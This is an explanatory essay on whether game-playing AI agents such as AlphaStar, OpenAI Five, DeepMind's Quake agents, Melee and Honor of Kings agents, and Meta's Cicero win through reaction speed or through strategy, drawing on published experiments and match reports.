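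Something similar applies to teamwork, which OpenAI named as the agents' main strength. The agents couldn't send one another messages, but Irpan pointed out that they hardly needed to, because each agent always saw the exact state of its teammates and could work out what they had just done. If a hero lost mana, the energy that powers abilities, and one of its abilities had become unavailable, it had just used that ability. He didn't find cooperation very surprising with such detailed information. The agents were also copies of one network, so each had in effect trained with teammates that made decisions exactly as it did.

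OpenAI used a setting called team spirit to make the heroes selfless, since information alone wouldn't have done so. The setting determined how much of each hero's reward came from its own success and how much from the team's average. OpenAI raised it during training until all the heroes shared the team's reward equally, so a hero that sacrificed itself to win a fight received the same reward as its teammates. OpenAI Five's teamwork thus combined an advantage in information, which a 217-millisecond delay would not remove, with a willingness to make sacrifices that a human team could in principle match.

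By April 2019, complaints about the agents' reflexes were harder to defend. Irpan wrote that their reactions against OG looked more believable, and that they played like someone with really good mechanics rather than superhuman ones. Some of their moves looked extremely difficult but possible for a person. He suspected that OpenAI had added a fixed delay between choosing an action and carrying it out, and the final version did work much like that.

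After the match, OG's captain, N0tail, said his team would certainly win at least one game out of five, and could win very reliably after 50 practice games. He thought the agents had exploitable flaws in how they played around vision, meaning what each team can see on the map. He may have been too optimistic, as losing players can be, but he evidently believed that OG could win by making better decisions, since no human team could match the agents' reaction speed through practice.

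## Do other agents still beat people when slowed to human speed?

OpenAI never published how much its longer delay weakened its agents, and DeepMind tested its caps on AlphaStar's actions only against other AI agents. Researchers have matched slower agents against people in other games, with mixed results. In the shooter Quake III Arena, strong players won only about a fifth of their games against agents with a human-like reaction delay. In Honor of Kings, a team game for phones, agents that took about 193 milliseconds to respond won 40 of 42 matches against professionals. But in the fighting game Super Smash Bros. Melee, agents with a delay of 200 milliseconds or more lost to a highly ranked player.

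### Slower agents in Capture the Flag

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained DeepMind's Quake agents to play Capture the Flag, mostly in teams of two. Each team has five minutes to carry the other's flag back to its own base as many times as it can. Shooting an opponent sends them back to their own base. The map changes every game, so nobody can memorise it. The agents saw only a low-resolution picture of the screen and the points scored, without the exact data on units that AlphaStar and OpenAI Five received.

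In a tournament with 40 people who had played first-person games before, pairs of people captured on average 16 fewer flags per game than pairs of agents. The agents were also much better shots. They hit with 80% of their attempts, against 48% for people, and tried to tag a newly visible opponent after 258 milliseconds on average, against 559. (People did better at long range, perhaps because they had a sharper picture and finer control.)

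To find out how much this mattered, Jaderberg and colleagues interfered with the agents' ability to fire, without retraining them, and had them play a team of Quake's scripted bots at the middle of five skill levels. When the agents' accuracy was reduced to about human level, they still beat the bots more often than people did, but their average lead in flags was about the same. Good aim was therefore probably a fair part of their advantage. Slowing their successful tags made no difference up to an average of 375 milliseconds, and at 448 milliseconds they still won 85% of games. But people took 627 milliseconds on the same measure, so even the agents slowed to 448 were considerably faster. The agents could also see and move at full speed throughout.

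Slowing an agent after training is a harsh test because, like AlphaStar's December agents, it has learned a strategy that suits its old speed. If it still wins, it evidently didn't need the speed against those opponents, but if it loses, an agent trained at the slower speed might still have found another way to win. To test whether strategy can make up for lost speed, researchers need to impose the limit during training.

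In *Capture the Flag* (2019), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind trained new agents that saw everything 267 milliseconds late. Intermediate players won 12% of their games against these agents, strong players won 21%, and people whose job was to look for weaknesses won 30%. In the 2018 study, two professional games testers with a similar job had won 25% of games against undelayed agents on changing maps, so the delay doesn't seem to have helped people much.

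DeepMind's announcement doesn't give the number of games, so these percentages are hard to interpret precisely. Some games may have been draws, so the agents didn't necessarily win the other 79% against strong players. If "strong" meant the same as in 2018, when it referred to the best fifth of the 40 participants, it is also a modest standard.

The delay seems fair. Undelayed agents took 258 milliseconds to attempt a tag, so if the delay simply added 267, the delayed agents would have taken about 525, close to the human average of 559. They tagged opponents about as often as people did but captured, picked up and recovered more flags, which suggests that they weren't winning by outshooting people.

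However, we can't attribute all of the remaining advantage to strategy, because moving efficiently through an unfamiliar maze also produces more captures and is partly execution. The agents did learn some behaviour closer to strategy, such as waiting in the enemy's base for the flag to reappear, defending their own base and following a teammate.

People could also beat the fast agents of 2018 with a plan. When DeepMind let the two games testers practise on one complex map that never changed, they were winning consistently after six hours. They studied the routes the agents preferred, drew maps, and coordinated their own captures to avoid those routes. The agents could still shoot faster and more accurately, but this didn't help much because they rarely met the testers. On changing maps, the testers found no such plan even after twelve hours of practice.

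### Why delay is hard to learn with

Super Smash Bros. Melee is a much harder game for a slow agent. Each player controls a fighter and tries to knock the other off a small stage. The game runs at 60 frames per second, and a few frames can decide an exchange.

The first strong learning agent for Melee had no added delay and chose an action every 33 milliseconds. Firoiu, Whitney and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, took it to two major tournaments, where it came out ahead of ten players ranked between 16th and 70th. In total, it knocked them out 65 times and lost 36 lives. It could play only one character on one stage. One player found that if he crouched at the edge of the stage, the agent didn't attack and eventually fell off the other side. As in Quake, very fast reactions didn't help the agent in a situation it had never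 learned to handle.

The next year, Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum (2018), in *At Human Speed*, delayed each of the agent's actions by putting it at the back of a queue. At step t, the agent sees the state of the game, s(t), and chooses an action, a(t). If d actions are already waiting, the game carries out a(t) only when it reaches state s(t + d). By then the agent's fighter may be in the air or stunned, and an attack that made sense in s(t) may miss or be impossible.

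Agents without special help cope badly with delayed reactions. Firoiu and colleagues trained agents on six Atari games with delays of up to 333 milliseconds. In five of the games, scores fell as the delay grew, while results for Ms. Pac-Man were mixed. In Melee, delay also made agents learn more slowly and do much worse against the game's built-in opponent.

These agents received the list of waiting actions along with the state, which in principle gave them all the information they needed, but the number of possible lists was a problem. With A available actions and a queue of length d, there are A^d possible lists for every game state. For the 2017 agent's 54 actions and a queue of six, that is 54⁶, or about 25 billion.

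The solution was to train a second network, P, to predict the next state from a state and an action. The agent starts from what it sees and applies P once for each waiting action:

ŝ(0) = s(t)

ŝ(i + 1) = P(ŝ(i), a(t − d + i))

After d rounds, ŝ(d) estimates the state in which the new action will take effect, and the agent chooses its action for that state. Firoiu and colleagues compare this to human perception, in which the brain constantly anticipates where moving objects will be, so people can return a tennis serve despite slow nerves.

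Training also has to account for the delay. A reward that arrives before step t + d can't result from a(t), so the learning method credits the action only with rewards from that step on. Otherwise, the agent would learn to repeat actions that had nothing to do with its success.

The method's predicting network treats the opponent as part of the environment, so it can extrapolate a jump that has already begun but can't predict what a person will choose next. With nine steps of delay, or 300 milliseconds, the agent also couldn't finish its predictions fast enough to play in real time.

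### The slowed Melee agents against a professional

Firoiu and colleagues tested their agents against Professor Pro, who was ranked first in the UK and 41st in the world. They considered 200 milliseconds the shortest plausible human reaction time.

| Delay | Steps predicted | Days of training | Games won–lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 ms | None | 7 | 0–6 |
| 200 ms | 6 of 6 | 3 | 3–5 |
| 233 ms | 7 of 7 | 10 | 2–5 |

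With prediction, the agents won a third of their games against a very good player. But even with the delay, they could take 1,800 actions a minute. Firoiu and colleagues note that top professionals rarely exceed 400, even in StarCraft. An agent held to human limits on both delay and action rate might have done worse.

The three results also come from only 21 games against one person. If prediction made no difference, there would be about a 15% chance that all three wins at 200 milliseconds would go to the agent that used it. Better evidence that prediction helps comes from three agents trained against one another, each with a delay of four steps. The one that predicted all four steps scored far higher than those that predicted two or none.

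When the same three kinds of agent trained against the game's built-in opponent instead, the ones that used prediction did slightly worse. That opponent is so easy to exploit that the extra skill wasn't worth the extra computation. Play that works against a weak opponent may fail against a strong one, which is a reason for caution about the 2018 Quake tests, where the slowed agents played only scripted bots.

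Training under a limit is the better test, but the Melee results show that it can mislead too. The agent without prediction lost every game, so someone who tested only that agent might have concluded that a slow agent can't compete. Its failure probably had more to do with the learning method than with the delay. A success can also mislead, because prediction recovers some of the lost execution without adding any strategy. An agent that correctly guesses where its opponent will be in 200 milliseconds can fight much as it did before. To show that strategy made up for the lost speed, researchers would also have to show that the slowed agent chose different plans, or that it won without doing better in fights. DeepMind's count of tags in Quake provides some evidence of this kind, but the Melee experiment has no equivalent.

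### Honor of Kings

Honor of Kings is much closer to Dota 2, with two teams of five heroes that each try to destroy the other's base. Tencent, the game's publisher, built agents that won by large margins.

Its earlier agent played one against one and chose an action every 133 milliseconds, which *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2019) describes as about the response time of top amateurs. This is only about half the typical human reaction time, so the agent still had an advantage in speed. It won best-of-five matches against five leading professionals, each playing a hero they specialised in, and lost only one of the 16 games. At a public event in Shanghai, where anyone who beat it would receive a phone worth $600, it won 2,096 of 2,100 games.

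These wins provide little evidence about strategy. Ye and colleagues chose the one-on-one mode because it is, in their words, "a pure arena for competing one's level of action control." With one hero on each side, players don't have to decide where to send teammates or how to divide gold among them.

The five-against-five agent is more relevant. According to *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), it took 193 milliseconds to respond in live games, including a 133-millisecond delay in observing the game and about 60 milliseconds of computation and network lag. It averaged 80.5 actions per minute (APM), compared with 80.3 for top players, and exceeded 300 APM 5% of the time, compared with 4% for those players. Its action rates were closer to theirs than AlphaStar's were to its opponents', and the comparison covers fast periods as well as averages. Like AlphaStar's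 figures, these don't show how difficult the actions were or whether the fast periods came during fights.

| Opponents | Heroes available | Matches | Won by the agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional teams, earlier version | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| Professional teams, February to April 2020 | 40 | 42 | 40 |
| Top-ranked public players, 1–5 May 2020 | 40 | 642,047 | 627,280 |

The professionals played weekly over ten weeks, and Tencent encouraged them to try different team strategies. Members of the public, who could play as often as they liked, had far more chances to find an exploit than AlphaStar's 90 opponents did, but they still lost 97.7% of their matches.

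Tencent didn't test how the delay affected the agents. Its experiments covered the training method, the way the agents estimated their prospects and the choice of heroes, but none varied speed. The matches therefore show that an agent with roughly human speed can beat professionals at this game, but not how much stronger a faster one would be. The agents' reaction time of 193 milliseconds is also still a little quicker than most people's.

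One of Tencent's experiments does isolate a strategic choice, which heroes to pick. With 40 heroes, there are over 200 billion ways to make up two teams, too many to check in advance as OpenAI did with 17 heroes, so Tencent's program searched through likely sequences of picks. In 1,000 matches for each comparison, the teams it picked won 68% against teams of the heroes with the best individual records, and 86% against random teams. Since the same version of the agent played both sides, better execution can't explain the difference.

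There is also some evidence that the agents' strategy works for people. Human teams usually send particular types of hero to each of the three lanes, and the agents seldom did. A professional coach called their way of sharing resources "a bit weird but effective". His team tried some of it and gained slightly more gold and experience in certain phases of the game. If people benefit from copying a strategy, its value can't depend entirely on the agent's speed. Irpan, by contrast, had doubted that AlphaStar's mass-Stalker army would work for people. However, the evidence here is one coach's impression of a small gain, which Tencent chose to publish.

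### StarCraft II after AlphaStar

Other groups have since built StarCraft II agents with much less computation than AlphaStar. *SCC* (2020) describes StarCraft Commander, which used roughly a tenth as much and beat Grandmaster players in test matches and top professionals at a live event.

In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, Huang and colleagues (2023) changed AlphaStar's training to produce ROA-Star, which they call "better and superhuman" compared with AlphaStar. They gave specific goals to the agents that search for weaknesses during training, which made those agents much better at finding them. They also trained their agents to model what the opponent was doing and respond to it during the game.

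Both changes help an agent respond to an opponent's strategy, but neither makes it act faster. If they account for ROA-Star's strength, AlphaStar could still have improved a good deal through better strategy. But an agent can combine better responses with very fast control, so a win over a professional doesn't show which of them was decisive. Finding out for SCC or ROA-Star would require at least a comparison like the one Korzekwa made for AlphaStar.

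### How much strategy do these games need?

The discount used in training gives a rough idea of how far ahead each agent had to look. For the 2017 Melee agent, a reward two seconds away lost half its value. Ye and colleagues report a half-life of 46 seconds for their one-on-one agent, although their discount factor of 0.997 gives 31 seconds if each step lasts 133 milliseconds. The half-life for OpenAI Five reached almost ten minutes, and AlphaStar's reward for winning had no discount.

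The Melee results are therefore weak evidence about slowed agents in StarCraft. A delay of 200 milliseconds is a tenth of the Melee agent's half-life, and it affects nearly every decision in a fight. In StarCraft, the same delay makes no practical difference to the choice of when to build a second base. An agent that can't win at Melee with human reactions might still win at StarCraft if it makes such choices well.

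In Quake, by contrast, the agents won with human-like delays, but the game has no economy and no army to build, and a player who gets tagged soon returns to the fight. Early choices rarely restrict what a team can do a few minutes later. A slowed agent can therefore win by navigating well and working with its teammate, without any of the long-term planning that critics doubted in AlphaStar.

Honor of Kings comes closest to the games in dispute, because its teams must choose heroes, divide resources and decide when to fight. But *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) rates it as simpler than Dota 2, with a smaller map, fewer abilities and items, and typically shorter games. Tencent's results make it more believable that OpenAI Five could have beaten professionals with fully human reactions. They are weaker evidence about StarCraft, where an agent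 can gain much more from controlling many units at once.

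## Did AlphaStar and OpenAI Five show strategic skill of their own?

Slowing an agent down shows how much it relies on speed, but not whether its plans are good. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five both won with play that experienced players found odd, which suggests that they had learned more than fast control. But there is little evidence that professionals gained anything by copying the agents, and people found weaknesses in both. It is also hard to tell how much the plan contributed to any win, because the best plan depends on how well a player can carry it out.

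### AlphaStar's workers and armies

In the December 2018 games, AlphaStar built more workers than professionals usually do. Irpan explains that players often stop before a base reaches its peak income, because each extra worker adds less than the last. AlphaStar kept adding workers until income peaked, even when this delayed its second base. It then had workers to spare, so losing a few to a raid did less harm. This choice affects the economy for much of the game and takes no unusual dexterity, which makes it better evidence of strategy than anything AlphaStar did in a battle. But Irpan didn't think it was entirely new, because people had massed workers before and AlphaStar took the idea further.

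AlphaStar also learned which units to build. Irpan believed it was the first StarCraft II agent to do so, since the leading agent before it, from Tencent, used combinations that people had designed. The agents that played TLO and MaNa preferred different units. According to *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration*, a report on the StarCraft site TL.net, one relied on Disruptors, while others massed Stalkers.

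This variety is weaker evidence of inventiveness than it seems, because DeepMind arranged for the agents to differ. Korzekwa notes that each agent had an incentive during training to use its own set of units.

The 2019 version relied even more clearly on human ideas. Vinyals and colleagues explain why an agent rarely discovers a new strategy by trying things at random. An agent that has learned to fight well with ground units will use flying units badly at first and lose more often, so training will push it back to ground units. To benefit from switching, it would have to stumble on the thousands of steps needed to build the new army and use it well. DeepMind avoided this problem by keeping the agents' play close to human games, and an ablation shows how much that mattered.

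| What the agent took from human games | Elo |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 149 |
| Imitation, with no further training | 936 |
| Imitation, then training against other agents | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for straying from human-like actions | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following human build orders | 1,540 |

Without human games, the agent rated well below StarCraft II's "very easy" bot (418). Training that started from imitation but then let the agent drift from human play added only 84 points. Keeping it close to human play throughout added another 520. These agents trained much less than the ones that played the public, and a longer run might have found more strategies without human games. Still, most of AlphaStar's strategies probably came from people, and its own contribution was to choose among them and refine them.

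Even with this help, AlphaStar's range of strategies could be narrow. *TStarBot-X* (2020), a paper on an openly released StarCraft II agent, includes a count of the units in AlphaStar's games against people. It reports that when AlphaStar played Zerg against Zerg, it built only four kinds of fighting or support unit in every game. The final version of AlphaStar still won five of its six games in this pairing, but it had few alternatives if an opponent learned to counter these units.

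### OpenAI Five's spending and early pressure

OpenAI Five learned without human games, so its habits are better evidence of original strategy, although OpenAI's staff chose its rewards. Berner and colleagues describe two differences from human play that lasted until the end of training. The agents moved heroes around the map much more often, whereas human teams usually assign each hero to an area and change this only occasionally. The agents also used up their resources sooner, including powerful abilities that take a long time to recharge, which people tend to save for a better opportunity.

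The most discussed example was the buyback, in which a player pays gold to revive a dead hero immediately. The agents bought heroes back early in the game, when human teams normally save the gold for equipment. OpenAI scripted the order in which the agents bought equipment, but the network had controlled buybacks since December 2018, so the early buybacks were learned.

Irpan thought the early buybacks might have some value, but couldn't tell whether they made sense or whether the agents were "just playing weird". Player.One's *AI sweeps TI8 champion OG Dota 2* reports that Greg Brockman of OpenAI said the choice was unsurprising because the agents generally favoured short-term gains. If he was right, the early buybacks may have come from the way training discounted later rewards, not from any insight into the game. The buybacks seemed to help in the first game against OG, but a team can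 win nearly all its games despite some bad habits, so its record doesn't show that each habit is good.

The early pressure is easier to defend as strategic skill. WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity* reports that in the second game against OG, the agents were taking barracks, the buildings that protect a team's base, after only 17 minutes. OG surrendered a few minutes later. ESTNN's *Dota 2* connects this style to the agents' habit of giving every hero some gold early.

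### Did professionals copy these ideas?

Several professionals praised the agents' ideas. TLO said AlphaStar had shown him strategies he hadn't thought of, and Blitz admired OpenAI Five's general strategy. Such comments show that the play looked sensible to an expert, but not that it would help anyone win. It is stronger evidence when professionals use an idea in tournaments, because a bad idea would lose them games. But players also adopt ideas because they are popular, so we would still need to compare results with and without the idea to know whether it helped.

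Players discussed AlphaStar's approach to workers in early 2019, but there is little sign that professionals adopted it as protection against raids over the next two years. ESTNN predicted that many teams would try to copy OpenAI Five's tactics, but advised against it because people can't judge as precisely as the agents how long a hero will survive or which enemy to attack. Professional teams were already using the agents' best-known lane swap, so it can't count as a tactic they adopted from OpenAI Five.

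An Honor of Kings coach said that his team gained slightly more gold and experience after trying some of the agents' methods, which is the closest thing to a measured benefit. There seems to be no comparable report for AlphaStar or OpenAI Five. Their ideas may have been poor, or they may work only for a player with an agent's level of control.

### How MaNa beat the camera agent

The best evidence against AlphaStar's strategic judgement is the game that MaNa won on 24 January 2019. A comment on Young's (2019) post about the game, *Human Ingenuity Beats AI's Machine Precision*, describes the decisive pattern. While AlphaStar was marching a large army towards MaNa's base, MaNa flew a couple of units into AlphaStar's base, where they could do some damage but couldn't threaten to win the game. AlphaStar marched its entire army home. MaNa flew his units away as the army arrived, waited for it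 to leave, and brought them back. AlphaStar responded the same way each time.

Players call this kind of raid harassment. TL.net's report on the matches credits MaNa's win to careful scouting and an overpowering army of Immortals. The raids presumably gave him time to build that army. AlphaStar's army was again mostly Stalkers, which Immortals counter. In December, AlphaStar had controlled its Stalkers well enough to beat Immortals anyway.

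Turning back was reasonable the first time. AlphaStar couldn't see what else was hidden in the fog, and another of Young's commenters pointed out that two raiders might be the front of a much larger attack. Its mistake was to march the whole army home again after seeing the raiders fly away. It had other options, none of which required fast control. It could have left a few units behind, or accepted the damage and attacked MaNa's base while it had the stronger army. It could also have built a Phoenix, a flying unit that can shoot down other flyers. A reader commenting on Korzekwa's article complained that the agent never worked this out.

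Korzekwa thought the camera and the agent's short training were probably the main causes of the loss, but he found it hard to dismiss the idea that AlphaStar had obvious weaknesses all along.

The camera can explain only part of what happened. Having to watch two places might make an agent miss a raid or respond late, but this agent responded to the raids with far too much of its army. The camera may still have contributed indirectly, because keeping the army together makes sense for an agent that can't watch two groups at once.

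Despite its short training, the agent had an estimated rating of over 7,000 MMR, according to TL.net's report, well above TLO's 6,336. If that estimate came from games against other agents, as DeepMind's internal ratings did, it wouldn't reflect a weakness that those agents never attacked.

More training would also have helped only if some training opponents used raids like MaNa's. Young suggested that such raids may have disappeared from training. If they didn't work well between agents, the agents that used them would have lost and dropped out, and later agents would have had no reason to remember how to counter them. Korzekwa similarly argued that agents learn to handle only the tactics their training opponents use. Without seeing the training games, he couldn't tell whether the December agents would have been vulnerable to the same tactic.

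### What ladder opponents saw

Players who faced suspected AlphaStar accounts on Battle.net in 2019 shared recordings of their games, and Korzekwa lists several other failures from these. The accounts sometimes trapped themselves in their own base with their buildings. They crowded their units into a dangerous bottleneck to reach one cleverly placed enemy, and failed to change tactics when their strategy wasn't working. Computer opponents had made mistakes like these since the original StarCraft.

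Lowko, a Dutch commentator who plays in the league for the top 2% of players, beat one of these accounts while streaming. He became suspicious near the end, when his opponent flew workers into his base to attack his units. The accounts thought to be AlphaStar were winning 90–95% of their matches early on, but the agent could still lose to someone well below professional level.

We can't tell from these reports how often the mistakes happened, because people are more likely to share a strange game than an ordinary one. The recordings also probably came from versions with less training than the final one.

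*Large Language Models Play StarCraft II* (2023) gives more specific examples of AlphaStar failing to adapt. In one game, it had a strong economy but kept making Roaches, a ground unit, after its Protoss opponent had built an army that beats them. In another, it built large numbers of Corruptors, flying units designed mostly to fight other flyers, against a Terran army of mostly ground units. AlphaStar was fast enough to build something else, so these look like strategic mistakes. However, the paper uses them to show that its own agent adapts better, and a handful of chosen examples can't show how often AlphaStar made such mistakes.

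### What the Arena tested

OpenAI opened the Arena in April 2019 partly to find out whether people could exploit OpenAI Five or beat it reliably. Irpan fully expected somebody to find a strategy that the agents couldn't handle. He noted that a version of the Go program AlphaGo had won all 60 games it played against professionals, but that far more than 60 people would be trying to beat OpenAI Five.

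Although the agents won over 99% of the games, 29 of the 3,193 teams beat them, winning 42 games in total. Since each of the 29 won at least once, at most 13 of them won more than once. Repeat wins are better evidence of a real weakness than single wins, because a team that plays only a few games is very unlikely to get lucky twice. But the number of wins doesn't show whether the teams found a plan the agents couldn't counter, as visitors did with the one-on-one bot, or simply played very well.

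Few teams won, which is also evidence in OpenAI Five's favour. Thousands of teams had four days to look for an easy trick, and if one existed, it didn't spread widely enough to produce many wins. But they had far less time than a professional team preparing for a match.

The captain of OG expected to beat OpenAI Five reliably after 50 games, while OpenAI Five had played about 45,000 years of Dota against itself. Irpan drew the broader lesson that people take pride in trying new things after seeing very few examples. Neither OpenAI Five nor AlphaStar kept training during its matches. Each network could remember the current game and respond to what its opponent had done, but only in ways it had learned beforehand. AlphaStar could in principle have remembered MaNa's earlier raids without having a better response to the next one.

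### Training agents to find weaknesses

DeepMind's remedy was to train some agents to find weaknesses in others. For the 2019 version, it trained three main agents, one for each race, alongside two kinds of exploiter. A main exploiter played only against the main agents. It joined the pool of opponents once it had beaten them in more than 70% of games, or after four billion steps if it hadn't, and then started again from the network that imitated people. A league exploiter looked for strategies that no agent in the pool could beat. Exploiters didn't need to be good all-round players, because even one that won with a single strange attack forced the main agents to learn to stop it.

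DeepMind also made the main agents play most often against opponents that gave them trouble. In half of a main agent's games, the chance of meeting a particular past opponent was proportional to

(1 − x)^p

where x is the agent's chance of beating that opponent and p is a positive number that sets how strongly to favour difficult ones. With p = 1, an opponent that the agent beats 60% of the time has a weight of 0.4, while one it beats 95% of the time has a weight of 0.05, so it meets the first eight times as often. This prevents a rare but effective trick from getting lost among hundreds of easy opponents. Another 15% of games were against past exploiters and older main agents that the agent had forgotten how to beat.

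The exploiters made the main agents considerably stronger, as measured by Elo. Vinyals and colleagues also tested the main agents against 17 fixed strategies that the agents hadn't met in training. As training went on, the main agents beat more of these strategies and lost less often to the main exploiters. Both results suggest that the remedy worked against the kinds of attack DeepMind tried.

But an exploiter can miss weaknesses. Each one started by imitating people, which helped it try human-like attacks, but it lacked anything like MaNa's understanding of the opponent. Huang and colleagues later found that exploiters with specific goals were much better at finding weaknesses, so DeepMind's had probably missed many. *TStarBot-X* describes an agent trained in a similar way with less computation. A Grandmaster player who tested it found it poor at doing several things at once and at coping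 with an opponent who did, which is close to the weakness that MaNa used.

Exploiters also don't make an agent adapt during a game. They give it more responses to choose from, but an opponent may still find a new strategy for which it has none.

### Why plan and control are hard to separate

The failures against MaNa and on the ladder show that AlphaStar's strategy had gaps, but not how much strategy contributed to its wins. That contribution is difficult to determine because some plans, such as massing Stalkers, are good only for a player who can control the army well.

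In Dota, OpenAI Five's win predictor gave a low value to Earthshaker, a hero whose Fissure ability raises a barrier across the ground. Berner and colleagues explain that the agents had trouble with the geometry of this ability, so Earthshaker did worse than other heroes in their training games. Avoiding him was a good choice for the agents, but a human team that copied it would be giving up a useful hero only because the agents played him badly.

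Tactical control can also make an opponent's plans unworkable. Irpan describes a match in which a human player chose a hero called Axe, planning to teleport next to the agents and trap them. Whenever he came within range, the agents immediately disabled him, so the plan was useless. Anyone who judged the plan by its result would have thought the human team strategically naive, but the plan might have worked well against human opponents.

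Suppose a professional wins 50% of games against equally good opponents. We then replace the professional's plan, control or both with an AI agent's and keep the same opponents.

| | Human control | AI control |
|---|---|---|
| Human plan | 50% | 80% |
| AI plan | 50% | 95% |

Replacing both the plan and the control raises the win rate from 50% to 95%, a gain of 45 points. If we replace the plan first, the win rate stays at 50% and replacing the control then adds all 45 points, so the plan seems to have contributed nothing. If we replace the control first, the win rate rises by 30 points to 80%, and replacing the plan adds the other 15. The plan's contribution is therefore 0 or 15 points, depending only on which we replace first.

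Both calculations are correct, but 15 of the 45 points appear only when the AI's plan and control are combined, so they can't be credited to either one alone. Splitting them equally would give the plan 7.5 points and the control 37.5, but an equal split is only a convention. The 15 points are also worth more than they might seem, because they improve the odds of winning from 4:1 to 19:1.

In this example, a critic could call the AI's plan worthless because professionals who tried it gained nothing, and a defender could answer that it turned a strong agent into one that almost never loses, even though they agree on every number in the table. For the same reason, the fact that professionals didn't adopt AlphaStar's ideas proves little. Their results with an AI plan provide only the bottom left of the table, and a plan can fail there while still being excellent for the agent.

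### How could researchers fill in such a table?

In DeepMind's experiment with different action caps, each agent trained under its own cap and could learn a plan to suit it. Plan and control therefore changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. To do that, researchers would have to hold one fixed while they changed the other, and test every combination against the same group of professionals on the same maps.

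To test the AI's plan with human control, professionals could learn an agent's build order and timing from recordings, then play many games with that plan and many with their usual one, in random order. They would need to practise the new plan first, or it would do badly just because it was unfamiliar. Their opponents would also need to practise against it, since surprise alone might make it do well.

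Researchers could test a human plan under AI control by giving AlphaStar a summary of a professional's strategy and comparing the results with games in which it chose its own strategy. AlphaStar's network can take such summaries from human games as an extra input, and in training it sometimes received rewards for following them. Each summary lists the player's first 20 units and buildings and what the player had built by the end of the game. DeepMind had already used fixed summaries to create the agents with 17 set strategies.

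The summary doesn't cover when to attack, where to expand or when to retreat, so AlphaStar would still make some of the strategic decisions. Researchers would have to decide which of these belong to the plan and find a way to hold them fixed too. Some decisions, such as whether to retreat from a fight, involve both strategy and execution, and classifying them as one or the other could change the answer.

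The experiment would also need many games. With 30 for each combination, as many as AlphaStar's final version played with each race, the difference between 80% and 95% would be only about 1.8 times its standard error. With 100, it would be about 3.3 times. To show that the plan helped the agent more than it helped people, the researchers would have to compare all four results, with about 250 games for each to get a gap of 2.8 standard errors. That comes to about 1,000 games, half of them between professionals. Neither DeepMind nor OpenAI published an experiment like this.

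### Can the agents plan, or do the games need less planning?

Like OpenAI Five, AlphaStar didn't search through possible futures before acting. *AI and Wargaming* (2020) concludes that AlphaStar's network learned some form of planning by itself, but good results alone can't establish that, because learned habits could produce many of the same moves.

Planning and habit would differ most in an unfamiliar situation. In the game against MaNa, AlphaStar turned its army back every time the raiders came, whereas a player who plans could work out that they would leave again and that the army should keep going. This is evidence that AlphaStar depended heavily on learned responses, but it comes from one game against an agent with limited training. People also rely on habit for much of a match, and they make mistakes under pressure.

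This leaves Korzekwa's two alternatives, that AI can plan over long periods or that StarCraft requires less planning than it seems to. MaNa's win favours the second, because two flying units could send the agent back and forth across the map even though its estimated rating was higher than most professionals ever reach.

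## What does Cicero show about strategy when speed hardly counts?

Fast control can't win a game of Diplomacy, so Cicero is better evidence than AlphaStar or OpenAI Five on whether AI can make good long-term choices. In 2022 it came second among the 19 regular players in an online league. It looked only one turn ahead and estimated how the game would end from there. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu et al., 2024) concluded that Cicero was strong because of its moves, and that people were still better at persuasion and deception.

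### What speed can't do in Diplomacy

Fighting in Diplomacy doesn't involve aim or timing, because all orders take effect together. The side with more support takes the region, and equal sides block each other. Each player starts with three or four units and has neighbours of similar strength, so an attack usually needs help from another player's units. Players have to predict what six others will order and persuade some of them to cooperate.

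A computer still has small advantages in execution. It doesn't mistype an order or forget a supporting unit, and it can compare more possibilities than a person. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022), a paper on an agent that plays without messages, reports that a unit has 26 valid orders on average. A player with five units therefore has about 12 million possible sets of orders (26⁵).

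### How Cicero chose its orders

Cicero starts with an imitation model, which predicts every player's orders from the board, the recent moves and the conversations Cicero has taken part in. Meta trained this model on games that people played on the website webDiplomacy.

A model that only imitates human players is easy to fool. Bakhtin and colleagues describe a position in which such a model, playing England, would send an army to Norway about 94% of the time. If Russia first thanks England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium, the model chooses Belgium 85% of the time, even though England has agreed to nothing. In human games, such thanks usually follow a real agreement, so the model had learned to act as if there were one.

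Cicero corrects these predictions with a planning method called piKL, which assumes that players want a high score but also tend to do what people usually do. Let τ(a) be the probability that the imitation model gives to a set of orders a, and Q(a) the player's expected share of the final score after giving those orders. The method predicts a with a probability proportional to

τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ)

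where λ sets how closely players stick to human habits. Suppose the imitation model gives 80% to an ordinary move and 20% to one that would raise the player's expected score by five percentage points. With λ = 0.05, the odds in favour of the ordinary move fall from 4:1 to 4/e, or about 1.5:1, so the better move now has a probability of 40%. With λ = 0.3 it has 23%, and with λ = 0.01 it has 97%. Cicero uses a range of values from 0.001 to 0.3, because some opponents follow habit more than others.

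A move's expected score depends on what the other players do, so Cicero updates its predictions over 256 rounds for each opponent. It handles each opponent separately, using only the conversation the two have shared, because Austria can't react to a secret deal between Cicero and Turkey. It then combines the six predictions and picks the orders with the highest expected score for itself, minus a small penalty for unusual orders. With the λ of 0.003 used here, the penalty in the example would be about 0.4 percentage points, so Cicero would choose the better move.

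### How the messages fit the plan

A separate language model writes Cicero's messages but doesn't choose its orders. For each message, the planning method supplies the orders Cicero plans to give this turn and the orders for the recipient that would help Cicero most, chosen from those the recipient might plausibly give. If the plan is to move into Bulgaria with Austria's support, the language model writes a request for that support.

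Bakhtin and colleagues had two expert players rate messages in 126 situations. They judged that 93% of Cicero's messages fitted its plan, compared with 83% when the language model had information about the board but not the plan. Both experts had co-written the paper, though they didn't know which version had written which message. Filters then removed messages that seemed nonsensical, contradicted the plan or gave away too much. The filters for nonsense alone rejected 53% of candidate messages in the league games.

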